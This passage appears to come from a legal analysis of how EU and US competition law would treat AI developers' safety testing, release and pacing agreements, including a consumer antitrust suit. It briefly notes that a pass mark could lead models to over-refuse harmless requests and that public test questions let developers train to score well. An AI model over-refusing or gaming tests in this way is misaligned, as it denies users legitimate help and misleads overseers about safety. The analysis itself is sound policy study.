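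David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. Clubic reports his view that they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. The similar EU doctrine is narrow. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the main project must be impossible without the restriction, not just more difficult. Developers running a joint testing programme could hardly show that it would be impossible without a ban on releases. The pacing agreement would have no separate main project for the restriction to support.

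His argument about output is stronger in principle. A catastrophe would destroy far more economic activity than a slowdown would, so an agreement that prevented one would leave customers with more in the long run. But the benefit depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the agreement reduces the risk, and an authority cannot determine either from the agreement itself. EU law considers such questions under the exception, where the developers have the burden of proof.

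The law firm Holland & Knight says a US court would view a collective promise to slow development very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. In Clubic, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a US consumer advocacy group, similarly thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by emphasising the slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. In the EU, changing the emphasis would help only if the companies also changed the content of the agreement, because an authority looks at what the provisions actually restrict.

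In 2014, US competition officials published a policy statement saying that companies could share information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures, without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for AI safety, but adds that the statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release timing.

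### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, asking it to treat the call for pacing as an unlawful agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on anticompetitive agreements. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a nationwide class of paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

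The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and its public endorsement the same day by OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as the other companies' acceptance. They claim that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They also trace the coordination back to the July statement by AI company employees. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so on its own.

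The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false. The US Supreme Court took a position much like the plaintiffs' in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete for contracts on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the dangers of competition as a defence.

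The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement existed. Stan notes that they cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, and rely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". But an executive can endorse a slowdown in general without agreeing to any particular limit. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

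The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from OpenAI. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement shows that the companies cooperated, but not what they worked on. Joint work on safety tests would be much easier to defend than a limit on training. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, although a company that wanted to obey the law would make the same request.

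The plaintiffs will also have difficulty showing that the alleged agreement harmed customers. Each company can say that it had its own reasons for caution. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, without needing an agreement with rivals. Even if the plaintiffs prove a joint slowdown, they must estimate what a subscription would have been worth with models that no one released. Their use of the July statement is also weak, because the signatories were asking the government to act, and US antitrust law generally protects such requests even when competitors make them together.

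European subscribers who brought a similar claim in a national court would also have to show that the companies coordinated and that this caused them a loss. They could recover only that loss, because EU law does not provide for triple damages.

The reported disputes in the American case have so far been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

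## The soft safe harbour, condition by condition

Of the three agreements, only the testing standard has a realistic chance of using the soft safe harbour, because the European Commission offers no equivalent for other kinds of sustainability agreement, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Developers would first have to persuade an authority that AI safety is a sustainability objective, and then meet all six conditions in paragraph 549 of the Horizontal Guidelines.

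### The six conditions

The European Commission sees three main ways a sustainability standard can harm competition. Competitors can use it to coordinate prices, shut out alternative standards, or exclude or discriminate against particular rivals. The safe harbour's conditions are meant to prevent these harms.

1. *An open process.* The participants must develop the standard transparently and let every interested competitor take part in choosing it. Otherwise a few companies could write requirements that suit their own products and that their rivals cannot meet.
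2. *No obligation on outsiders.* The participants must not oblige other companies to comply, directly or indirectly. A company that stays out must be able to go on selling products that meet the legal requirements, so that customers keep an alternative.
3. *Freedom to go higher.* The participants may bind themselves to the standard, but each must remain free to exceed it. The carmakers in *Car Emissions* gave up that freedom.
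4. *No unnecessary exchange of sensitive information.* The participants may share commercially sensitive information only if the standard objectively requires it and only in proportion to that need. Meetings about a standard could otherwise help them to coordinate prices or launches.
5. *Open access to the result.* Every company must have effective and non-discriminatory access to the finished standard and to any label that goes with it, even if it joins late. Otherwise the participants could keep a valuable label for themselves.
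6. *Limited harm to customers.* Either the standard must not significantly raise the price or reduce the quality of the products, or the participants' combined share must not exceed 20% of any market that the standard affects. The danger here is that cheaper versions of a product disappear and customers have nowhere else to go.

The most generous of these terms is the permission to make a standard binding on its participants, which Murray calls a "step change". The Commission is much stricter in its chapter on ordinary technical standards. There it gives general reassurance only to standards that nobody has to follow, and warns that an agreement to make only compliant products could restrict competition by object. Developers would therefore benefit if an authority accepted their tests as a sustainability standard, since a test they could skip when in a hurry would provide little safety.

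The market share limit is stricter than it looks because, as Gassler explains, the Commission counts everything the participants sell in the market, including products the standard does not cover. A developer could not stay below 20% by applying the tests only to its newest model.

The Commission says a standard is more likely to achieve its aim if it provides for monitoring, but does not require it, so developers could meet all six conditions without anyone verifying that they comply. This is a bigger weakness for AI than for most products, because customers cannot tell from using a model whether its developer ran the tests, or ran them properly.

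### What "soft" means

A standard that misses a condition is not presumed illegal. The European Commission and national authorities can still intervene against a standard that meets every condition if it appreciably restricts competition. The Commission's example is a group of separate standards, adopted by different companies, that together raise prices or reduce quality significantly. AI safety could easily produce such a group, because separate tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and deception might each delay a model by a week or two but together could delay it by months.

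Colangelo sees the harbour as a flexible addition to a chapter in which the Commission cautiously kept to its traditional approach. The harbour protects developers less than a block exemption would.

If a standard misses a condition, an authority assesses it individually. It considers the same factors, along with whether outsiders can join and how much the standard affects the market. The effect may be small if customers can choose other standards or products that follow none, or if the participants have only created a label and can still sell products without it. Unless they restrict competition by object, standards among companies with a combined market share of up to 10% generally escape the ban anyway, because the Commission considers such agreements too minor.

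An agreement may be allowed even when its parties have a large market share. In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, food manufacturers with 70% of sales in a member state agree on recommended fat levels for certain processed foods. A national advertising campaign then turns the recommendation into a maximum that every manufacturer is likely to follow. Customers who like fatty food lose some choice, but the Commission considers the agreement unlikely to restrict competition. The manufacturers continue to compete on price, taste, size and branding, and may compete to offer the least fat. AI developers who adopted common tests could similarly argue that they still compete on everything else, and on how far they exceed the minimum.

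### Cereal, fruit and clothing

Three more of the Commission's hypothetical examples show how much it will accept. In the first, breakfast cereal makers have enlarged their boxes to attract shoppers, and the boxes now contain about 15% more packaging than they need. The whole industry agrees to limit the excess to 3%. Packaging accounts for 6% of the wholesale price and its cost falls by about 10%, so the wholesale price drops by about 0.5% and the retail price by 0 to 0.5%. The producers make their decision public, exchange no sensitive information and remain free to cut packaging further. Although the agreement covers 100% of the market, it falls within the soft safe harbour because it does not raise prices or make the cereal worse.

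The second example relies on market share. A non-governmental organisation and several fruit traders create a label for tropical fruit from producers who pay living wages and do not use child labour. The labelled fruit costs more than other fruit, but the traders' market shares range from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes, exactly the limit. The traders also continue to sell unlabelled fruit.

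The third example, Fair Clothing, is the closest to an AI safety standard. About 85% of the clothing sold in the EU carries a label whose users have promised to sell only clothes made by workers paid at least a minimum wage. The workers' wages have risen by 20% on average. Wages make up around 30% of the local cost of producing a cotton shirt, so that cost would rise by at most 6%. Brands and shops then add 200% to 300% to cover transport, distribution and other costs, so the final price would rise by at most 1.5% to 2%. Estimates of the actual change range from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 0.8%, and are not statistically different from zero.

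The Commission concludes that Fair Clothing falls outside Article 101(1) based on its effect on prices, without mentioning the harbour. Like the testing standard, Fair Clothing covers most of an industry, applies to everything its participants sell, and mainly protects people who are not their customers. But AI developers could not rely on it entirely. The Commission stresses that intense competition in clothing stops companies from using the label as an excuse to charge more, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. Fair Clothing also leaves the clothes unchanged, while safety tests can affect what a model does and when customers get it.

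### The testing standard and the rules on openness

The testing standard meets two of the conditions by design, because it binds only the developers who adopt it and each of them can test more than the minimum.

The open-process condition is harder to meet. Three or four leading developers would not meet it if they wrote the tests among themselves and then invited everyone else to adopt them. They would have to let every interested competitor help write the tests, including start-ups, developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Chinese companies. American developers might refuse to discuss tests for cyberattacks with Chinese rivals, and their government might object too. In the chapter on technical standards, the European Commission accepts that a small group can start the work so that it moves quickly, provided that all competitors can take part at the major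 milestones. It is less clear that a sustainability standard developed this way could use the harbour, because the Commission's condition for those standards contains no such exception.

Taking part would not help a rival much if the requirements were written to its disadvantage. The same chapter gives an example in which an industry sets a safety standard that a new entrant cannot meet, even though the entrant's product performs just as well. The Commission considers such a standard likely to restrict competition, because nothing justifies the difference in treatment.

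AI developers could create the same problem by requiring every participant to monitor its users and block suspicious accounts. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do this, because people run the model on their own computers. It could reasonably complain if its model were no more dangerous than the others. But if users could easily remove the model's safeguards, the leading developers would have an objective reason to treat that developer differently. Most of this dispute would be avoided if the standard specified how much dangerous help a model may give and let each developer choose how to meet that limit.

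The condition on information exchange is easier to meet, because the testing standard requires developers to share methods and not results. The Commission generally does not regard non-confidential technical matters, such as standards and health and safety, as commercially sensitive. Results for unreleased models are riskier to share, because the Commission has treated exchanges about future product characteristics as a restriction by object, citing *Car Emissions*. Developers could send their results to an independent trustee who passes on only what the others need to know, such as whether a test is too easy to be useful. The Commission recommends trustees for this purpose.

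### Price and quality

The leading developers could not use the 20% alternative. Each competes in several markets, including chat assistants, coding tools and the sale of model access to other businesses, and a combined share above 20% in any one affected market would disqualify them. A market broad enough to bring their combined share below 20% would have to include products that customers do not treat as substitutes for frontier models. A group of small developers could use the alternative, even for a standard that made their models much more expensive, but their models are not the ones that cause most concern. The leading developers would therefore have to show that the tests do not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

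The European Commission sets no percentage above which a price rise is significant. It says this depends on the product and the market, but its examples offer a rough guide. It sees no problem with the clothing label, which raises prices by 2% at most, whereas it finds an appreciable harm to competition when manufacturers stop selling their cheapest washing machines and the affected buyers pay at least €40 to €70 more.

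Testing a model once before its release would probably cost the leading developers little in comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the common tests cost €10 million per model. A developer that earns €2 billion from a model would spend 0.5% of that revenue on them, and one that earns €50 million would spend 20%. The leaders might not raise prices even by 0.5%, because the cost of the tests does not depend on how much customers use the model. Economists expect such fixed costs to affect prices less than costs that rise with each sale, and the Commission makes the same point about savings in fixed costs. Common tests could even save money if developers no longer had to design their own.

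The small developer is in a worse position. It could stay out, but business customers might come to expect the tests, and it would then have to pay for testing or lose those customers. The participants could reduce this problem by requiring tests only for models above a capability threshold, since most small companies do not build such models.

The sixth condition mentions only price and quality, not delay. But customers who wait for a better model use a worse one in the meantime, so an authority would probably treat a long delay as a loss of quality. Suppose each developer releases a model every four months and the tests add three weeks. Every model then arrives three weeks late, but the interval between releases is still four months, so the delay does not accumulate. Customers spend about a sixth of their time with an older model than they would otherwise have had. If the tests added three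 months, that share would be three-quarters.

Only the delay added by the agreement counts, because the Commission compares the market with what it would have been without the agreement. Developers already test their models before release, partly because the AI Act requires it. If a developer would have spent two weeks testing whether its model helps with biological weapons anyway, and the common test takes three, the agreement delays the model by one week. Three additional weeks would probably be acceptable too, especially if developers could run the tests while they prepared the launch. This is a guess, since none of the Commission's examples involves a standard that delays a product.

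Developers might also make their models refuse more requests. The testing standard does not require this, so an authority could attribute the refusals to each developer's own choice, unless the standard set a pass mark. A pass mark would give developers a reason to train their models to refuse anything resembling a test question, including harmless questions from biologists and security researchers.

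Anthropic's experience suggests that refusals need not be the main drawback of safety filters. It reported in early 2025 that filters against misuse had increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It has since reported cheaper versions. The small average increase in refusals could hide a serious loss for a few customers, but a standard that required every developer to run expensive filters on every answer would be more likely to fail because it raised prices than because of refusals. The testing standard requires no filters.

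Developers could add that tests improve quality. The Commission accepts that quality and safety standards can do so. A company that uses a model to handle its customers' data benefits if the model is harder to trick into leaking it. Protection for people who do not use the model could count only under Article 101(3), because the sixth condition concerns the products that customers buy.

### Tests that developers cannot publish

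Openness works well for cereal boxes, because publishing the 3% limit harms no one and any producer can check its own boxes. But some AI tests lose their value, or become dangerous, once they are public. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may consist of detailed questions and correct answers, and an attacker could use both. Publishing even harmless questions is a problem, because a developer could train its model on them and score well without making the model safer.

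The open process does not require developers to publish their test questions. According to the European Commission, transparency in setting a standard means that interested parties can find out in good time about planned, current and completed work. Developers could publish the dangers they intend to test for, their timetable, how they make decisions and the level of performance they regard as dangerous.

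Access to the finished standard is the harder condition to meet, because a company cannot comply with requirements it has never seen. The Commission asks for "effective and non-discriminatory" access, which does not necessarily mean publication. Developers could therefore give the full tests to any company that meets published security requirements, such as keeping the material on protected computers and vetting the staff who handle it.

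A case about ship safety gives this idea some support. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them. In 2009 the Commission was concerned that their international association was keeping qualified societies out, and it accepted commitments from the association to open up its membership and technical work. It still let the association set strict membership criteria, because only technically competent societies could do the work well. By analogy, AI developers could insist on good security if they applied the same rule to themselves. If the founders of a standard exempted themselves from the checks, or decided case by case which newcomers they trusted, the requirement would become a way to exclude rivals.

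Alternatively, an independent organisation could hold the tests and run them on every participant's models, so that no developer could see the questions or train on them. The Commission is wary of giving one organisation the exclusive right to test compliance with a standard. It says that exclusivity can be justified for a limited period, for example to recover high start-up costs, and that fees should be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing. Developers could argue that secrecy also justifies exclusivity, since each additional tester makes a leak more likely. The participants could also approve several testers with sufficient security, which would weaken the objection about exclusivity but increase the risk of a leak.

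Secret tests would still put newcomers at a disadvantage. The leading developers would probably understand a failure more easily, because they have larger safety teams and may have helped to write the questions. A developer whose model fails needs to know why to correct it, but a useful explanation gives away part of the test, and giving away too much would make the test useless. If the testers explained too little, an authority could find that small developers did not have effective access. The six conditions do not resolve this conflict. The sensible reading is that controlled access is enough when publication would be dangerous, but developers would be relying on their own interpretation, because Chapter 9 does not deal with standards whose contents must stay secret.

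### Labels and outsiders

The European Commission is least concerned about labels that leave everyone free to buy and sell other products. With fair-trade fruit, for example, only shoppers who care about farm workers pay more, and each labelled pineapple does some good regardless of what the rest of the market does.

A label for tested AI models would help some customers in the same way. A hospital or bank that would suffer from a faulty model has a reason to choose a tested one. But the worst risks come from people who would prefer an untested model. Someone planning a cyberattack will not look for a safety label, and the victims do not choose the model. A developer could also use the label for its main product while selling a more capable, untested model beside it. Allowing this would reduce the harm to competition but also remove most of the safety benefit.

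A standard that covered every frontier model its participants sell would be better for safety, and the safe harbour permits it because participants may bind themselves. Participants in Fair Clothing similarly promise not to sell non-compliant clothes. The remaining problem is that the standard would not cover developers who do not take part.

Participants may not deal with that problem by pressuring outsiders to comply. An agreement to apply direct pressure would be a restriction by object, even if the standard itself were harmless, and indirect pressure would breach the condition that protects outsiders. Google, for example, develops its own models and also rents computing power to other developers. If the participants agreed that Google would refuse to serve developers who skipped the tests, they would be imposing the standard on companies that had not accepted it.

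They can still lawfully influence outsiders by making the standard cheap and easy to adopt, publishing a list of the companies that have adopted it, and campaigning generally about the dangers of untested models without naming a rival's product. They can also ask governments to make the tests compulsory, which would bind the outsiders as well. The Commission treats information about public policy, including information for joint lobbying, as generally not sensitive. Until there is such a law, the safe harbour leaves the most reckless developer free to sell a model that has not passed the common tests, provided that it complies with existing law. That is reasonable for fruit, where the aim is to give customers a better choice, but it is a serious limitation if a single dangerous model could cause the harm.

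### Where the conditional release agreement drops out

The conditional release agreement could meet the conditions on openness. Its participants could invite every competitor to join, impose no obligations on outsiders, set their safeguard standard as a minimum and give everyone access to it. They would have to be more careful about sharing information, because they would need to know whether a rival's unreleased model had reached the agreed capability level, but an independent evaluator could confirm this.

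However, the agreement may fail earlier if an authority treats the delayed releases as a limit on output, which would disqualify it as a sustainability standard. Developers could reply that, according to the European Commission, a sustainability standard that is likely to reduce output may still qualify for the exception in Article 101(3). This suggests that a standard can lead to lower output without losing its status, as long as the participants have not agreed to limit output directly. A requirement to have good safeguards is easier to defend on this basis than a ban on selling.

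Even if an authority accepted this argument, the agreement would have to pass the test on price and quality, because the leading developers are too large to use the 20% alternative. The result would depend on how hard the safeguards are to put in place. If developers already have safeguards that meet the standard and need two weeks to install them, customers lose little, and the agreement resembles the testing standard with a pass mark. If no one knows how to build such safeguards, customers lose access to the most capable models until someone works it out, and an authority is unlikely to call that loss of quality insignificant.

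When they signed, developers would not know which of these situations would apply. The same agreement might fall within the harbour for the first model that reached the capability level and outside it for the next. It would also be most likely to lose protection when safeguards were hardest to build, which is when holding a model back would do the most for safety. If it lost protection, its participants would need to justify it under Article 101(3).

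## Counting benefits to society as benefits to consumers

Developers who rely on Article 101(3) must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. This is awkward for safety cooperation, because such an agreement raises prices or delays releases for customers, while many of the people it protects may never buy a frontier model.

The European Commission uses "consumers" to mean all direct and indirect customers for the products an agreement covers, including businesses. A bank that builds an AI model into its software is a consumer, and so is a student with a chatbot subscription. Consumers receive a fair share if the agreement's benefits to them as a group at least make up for its harm to them, even if some individual customers lose.

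Developers must first prove that there is a benefit. The Commission interprets efficiency gains broadly, to include better products and more resilient infrastructure, but the gains must be "objective, concrete and verifiable". Companies that claim their agreement reduces water pollution, for example, have to explain exactly how and estimate by how much.

### Three kinds of benefit

The European Commission uses the term "individual use value" for what customers gain from using a product. Organic vegetables may taste better or be healthier, and durable materials may last longer than plastic. Concentrated detergent in small bottles costs less to pack and transport, which may lower its price. In AI, a common standard might make models less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake. But testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons gives no such benefit to customers who would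 never ask for that help.

Individual non-use value is what customers gain from knowing that a product does less harm to others. Some people choose a washing liquid because it contaminates the water less, even though it cleans no better, and some pay more for furniture made of sustainably grown wood. The Commission measures this benefit by what customers are willing to pay, so cleaner rivers count here only to the extent that buyers of washing liquid value them.

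Collective benefits reach a wider part of society whether or not customers care about them. Customers may refuse to pay extra for a product made with a green but costly technology, because each purchase makes little difference to the environment and everyone shares the result. Producers that agree to abandon the polluting technology can create a benefit that no customer would have paid for alone. Preventing an AI catastrophe is mainly a collective benefit, since nobody can noticeably reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic by choosing a safer chatbot.

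Companies may combine all three kinds of benefit or rely on whichever they can prove best.

### The overlap test

Authorities normally weigh an agreement's benefits and harm within the same market. They can also count benefits in a related market if substantially the same consumers are affected in both. The European Commission extends this idea "by analogy" to collective benefits, which go to society at large. It counts them if the consumers who bear the harm substantially overlap with, or are part of, the group that benefits.

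The cleaner air from less polluting fuel passes this test, because the drivers who buy the fuel also breathe the air. The benefits of sustainable cotton probably fail it. Growing the cotton takes less fertiliser and water, which helps people who live where it grows, but few of them buy the clothes. The clothing companies could therefore count these benefits only as far as their customers are willing to pay more for such clothes.

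Companies that rely on collective benefits must do four things:

1. describe the benefits clearly and provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to occur;
2. define who receives them;
3. show that the consumers in the market substantially overlap with these people or form part of them;
4. show that the consumers' share of the benefits, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm to them.

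The last two requirements are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fuel agreement costs drivers €100 million and produces cleaner air worth €150 million. If drivers receive 80% of that benefit, their share is worth €120 million and the agreement passes. If they receive 50%, their share is worth only €75 million and the agreement fails, even though drivers are among the beneficiaries and society as a whole is €50 million better off.

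The agreement usually has to cover much of the market too. If only two out of ten washing machine producers gave up their most polluting models, customers could buy similar models from the other eight. The Commission adds that an agreement with so little coverage would do less harm to competition.

### The washing machine example

The European Commission's fullest example of how the exception works also involves washing machines. In it, all the producers agree to stop making and selling machines in energy categories F to H within two years. These machines make up about 35% of sales and are cheaper to buy, but use more electricity and water. People who would have chosen one must pay at least €40 to €70 more, so the producers need the exception.

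They probably qualify for it because their customers save money. The average buyer recovers the higher price through lower bills within one to two years, the overwhelming majority recover it within four, and the machines last at least five. For example, a buyer who pays €60 more and saves €40 a year breaks even after 18 months and is €140 better off after five years. Many people had chosen the cheaper machines because they found it hard to weigh future savings against a higher price today, and the industry's advertising campaigns had not changed this.

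The Commission then adds the environmental benefits. Power stations pollute less when machines use less electricity, and lower water use reduces water pollution. Buyers of washing machines make up the overwhelming majority of the population, so they receive a share of both benefits. The Commission counts lower pollution only to the extent that other rules do not already address it. Under the EU's cap on carbon emissions, for example, other companies can use the allowances that a power station saves. Similarly, AI developers could not count safety measures that the AI Act already requires.

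This example would give developers limited help, because the savings on bills satisfy the condition on their own, without any environmental benefit. None of the Commission's worked examples relies on collective benefits alone, but an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe might have to.

The Commission was more generous in a real case. In February 2000 it exempted an agreement between nearly all European manufacturers and importers of washing machines, acting through their trade association, CECED. They agreed to stop producing or importing machines with high energy consumption, and the exemption lasted until the end of 2001 (Agence Europe, *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines*, 2000). The Commission stressed the reduction in emissions from electricity generation, according to vLex, a legal information service.

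In its decision, the Commission put a price on each tonne of avoided carbon dioxide and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase costs. It concluded that consumers would have received a fair share even if no individual buyer had saved anything. The Commission's guidelines now require it to separate the buyers' share of the cleaner air from everyone else's, but it did not do so in this decision.

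### Whether AI customers would be among the victims

AI developers could show more easily than most polluters that their customers "form part of" the group that benefits from preventing harm. A factory's smoke mainly harms its neighbours, few of whom may buy what it makes. An engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure would harm people whether or not they used AI, so customers would be among those who benefit from preventing it.

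However, the European Commission says in a footnote to the guidelines that a substantial overlap between consumers and beneficiaries is less likely when collective benefits are dispersed among a large section of society. The benefits of preventing a catastrophe are about as dispersed as possible. This would be a serious problem for a product with few buyers, who would receive only a tiny part of the benefit, but frontier AI has many. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about a third of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025. Many others deal with businesses that use AI, and developers could argue that these people are indirect customers.

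Agreements to reduce other AI harms would fail the test. If developers agreed to pay a living wage to the people who label their training data in Kenya, most of the benefit would go to those workers, as it does with the cotton growers. An agreement to use less water at a data centre would mainly help people living nearby.

Some arguments for slowing AI rest on the enormous number of people who would never be born if humanity died out. The Commission counts future benefits only to the extent that they reach consumers in the relevant market, so developers could count benefits to these people only if they were future customers.

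### A break-even calculation

It is much harder to prove that AI customers would gain more than they lose. The calculation below shows how much an agreement would have to reduce the risk to offset customers' losses. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agreement is necessary for the benefit, which is a separate condition.

Suppose an agreement makes EU consumers pay €500 million more a year for AI, and a catastrophe would cost the EU €2 trillion, somewhat more than a tenth of its yearly output. To break even, the agreement must reduce the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points (€500 million divided by €2 trillion), for example from 0.2% to 0.175%.

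This calculation counts everyone's losses, whereas the Commission counts only those of consumers in the market. If those consumers would bear 60% of the loss, or €1.2 trillion, the agreement must reduce the yearly probability of the loss by about 0.042 percentage points.

The Commission also requires companies to discount future benefits. Suppose customers start paying now but each year's payment reduces the risk only five years later. At a 4% discount rate, a benefit of €1 in five years is worth about 82 cents today. The necessary reduction then rises to about 0.051 percentage points, twice the original figure.

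The general formula is:

necessary reduction in yearly probability = C × (1 + r)^t ÷ (s × L)

Here C is the yearly cost to consumers, L is the total loss in a catastrophe, s is the share of that loss that consumers bear, r is the discount rate and t is the delay in years.

The cost to consumers matters as much as the size of the loss. It includes higher prices and the value customers lose by waiting for better models, so it would differ greatly between the three agreements. The costs in this table are also invented, and the results are in percentage points a year.

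| Agreement and yearly cost to consumers | Counting everyone's losses | If consumers bear 60% of the loss | If the benefit also comes five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standard, €50 million | 0.0025 | 0.0042 | 0.0051 |
| Conditional release agreement, €500 million | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Pacing agreement, €20 billion | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

An agreement can reduce the yearly probability by 2 percentage points only if that probability is already at least 2%. A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years. The participants in this pacing agreement would have to tell a competition authority that their industry was at least that dangerous, and their lawyers would probably be reluctant to put that in writing.

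### How a disputed probability decides the result

Suppose two experts assess the agreement that costs €500 million. They agree that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, but one thinks the risk is 0.5% a year and the other 0.05%. By the first expert's estimate, the agreement reduces the yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth €1 billion a year, twice its cost. By the second's, it is worth €100 million a year, a fifth of its cost. If consumers bear 60% of the loss and the benefit comes five years late, even the first expert's figure falls to about €493 million, just under the agreement's cost, so the agreement fails.

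Real experts disagree by large factors too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

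Because the developers have the burden of proof, an authority does not have to decide which group is right. It could find both estimates credible and conclude that the developers had therefore not shown that consumers would benefit.

Developers could avoid this problem by assuming a larger loss. If a catastrophe would cost €200 trillion, the necessary reduction in its probability becomes a hundred times smaller. But if the assumed loss is large enough, almost any agreement passes, including one that costs customers many billions a year and hardly affects safety, so an authority would have good reason to distrust the calculation. If it insisted on a well-established probability, however, it could never exempt an agreement to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened, no matter how serious the danger.

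Developers outside the agreement add to the uncertainty. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5%, but 0.3 percentage points of it come from companies that did not join. The agreement can then affect only the remaining 0.2 points, and reducing those by a tenth is worth €400 million, less than the agreement costs. The environmental benefit of replacing washing machines grows roughly in line with the number replaced, but a single AI developer outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe, so an agreement that covers 90% of the market might prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

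### Evidence for a harm that has not happened

Developers can support their estimate of the loss better than their estimate of its probability. Past disasters, though not caused by AI, give an idea of what a pandemic or a large cyberattack can cost, but not of how likely AI is to cause a worse one. The EU's output fell by about 6% in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The US government estimated that NotPetya, a malware attack in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide.

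Companies that reduce carbon emissions have a much easier task. A washing machine producer can measure how much electricity its new models save, calculate the emissions avoided and multiply them by a published estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency put that harm at about $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, or between $120 and $340 depending on the discount rate. Economists argue about these figures and governments revise them, but scientists have measured the warming. A company can also use the published estimates without making its own. AI developers have no comparable unit of danger that they could measure before and after an agreement and convert into money.

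Engineers have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare to count. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. AI developers could similarly estimate how often attackers would try to make a biological weapon, how often a model's help would make the difference and how often a common test would reveal the problem in time. But engineers had records of how often pumps fail, whereas developers have little data on would-be attackers, who also change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Even the nuclear estimate was more uncertain than the study had stated. After reviewers found this, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before part of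 the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

If companies lack the data to analyse the benefits quantitatively, the European Commission may consider other evidence, provided that it shows "a clearly identifiable positive impact" on consumers in the market, "not a marginal one". The Commission admits that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and promises more guidance once it has dealt with enough cases.

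This is probably the developers' best argument, but it only excuses them from producing numbers. They must still prove that the benefit exists and is more than marginal, and it is unclear what "marginal" means for a small probability of a very large loss. In the invented calculation, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is worth up to €1 billion a year, although it sounds marginal. An authority should judge the benefit by its expected value, because a safeguard such as a fire door can be worth having even if it does nothing in most years. But the authority cannot estimate that value without the missing numbers.

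The allowance is therefore most useful for agreements that do little harm to consumers, especially as the Commission does not require a detailed assessment where the harm is clearly insignificant compared with the potential benefits. Under the testing standard, developers could document particular successes. For example, a common test might reveal that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and independent evaluators might confirm that the developer corrected this before release. No one could express this benefit as a probability, but it would be identifiable, and the harm to customers would be small. The pacing agreement would do large and immediate harm to customers, and its participants could not point to a specific danger that it had removed.

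The Commission says that reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations may be particularly valuable evidence. The most obvious one for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and supported by over 30 countries and several international organisations. Developers could cite it to show that people outside the industry take the risks of biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control seriously, and to identify who would be harmed, which would help them with the first two of the Commission's four requirements.

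Developers could not use the report to show that customers would gain more than they lost. The report summarises research on the risks and ways to reduce them, and it describes experts as divided on how likely loss of control is. It does not estimate how much a particular agreement between developers would reduce any of these risks. Developers would need evidence about their own agreement, ideally from evaluators who could compare what companies did before and after joining it.

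### Asking customers what safety is worth

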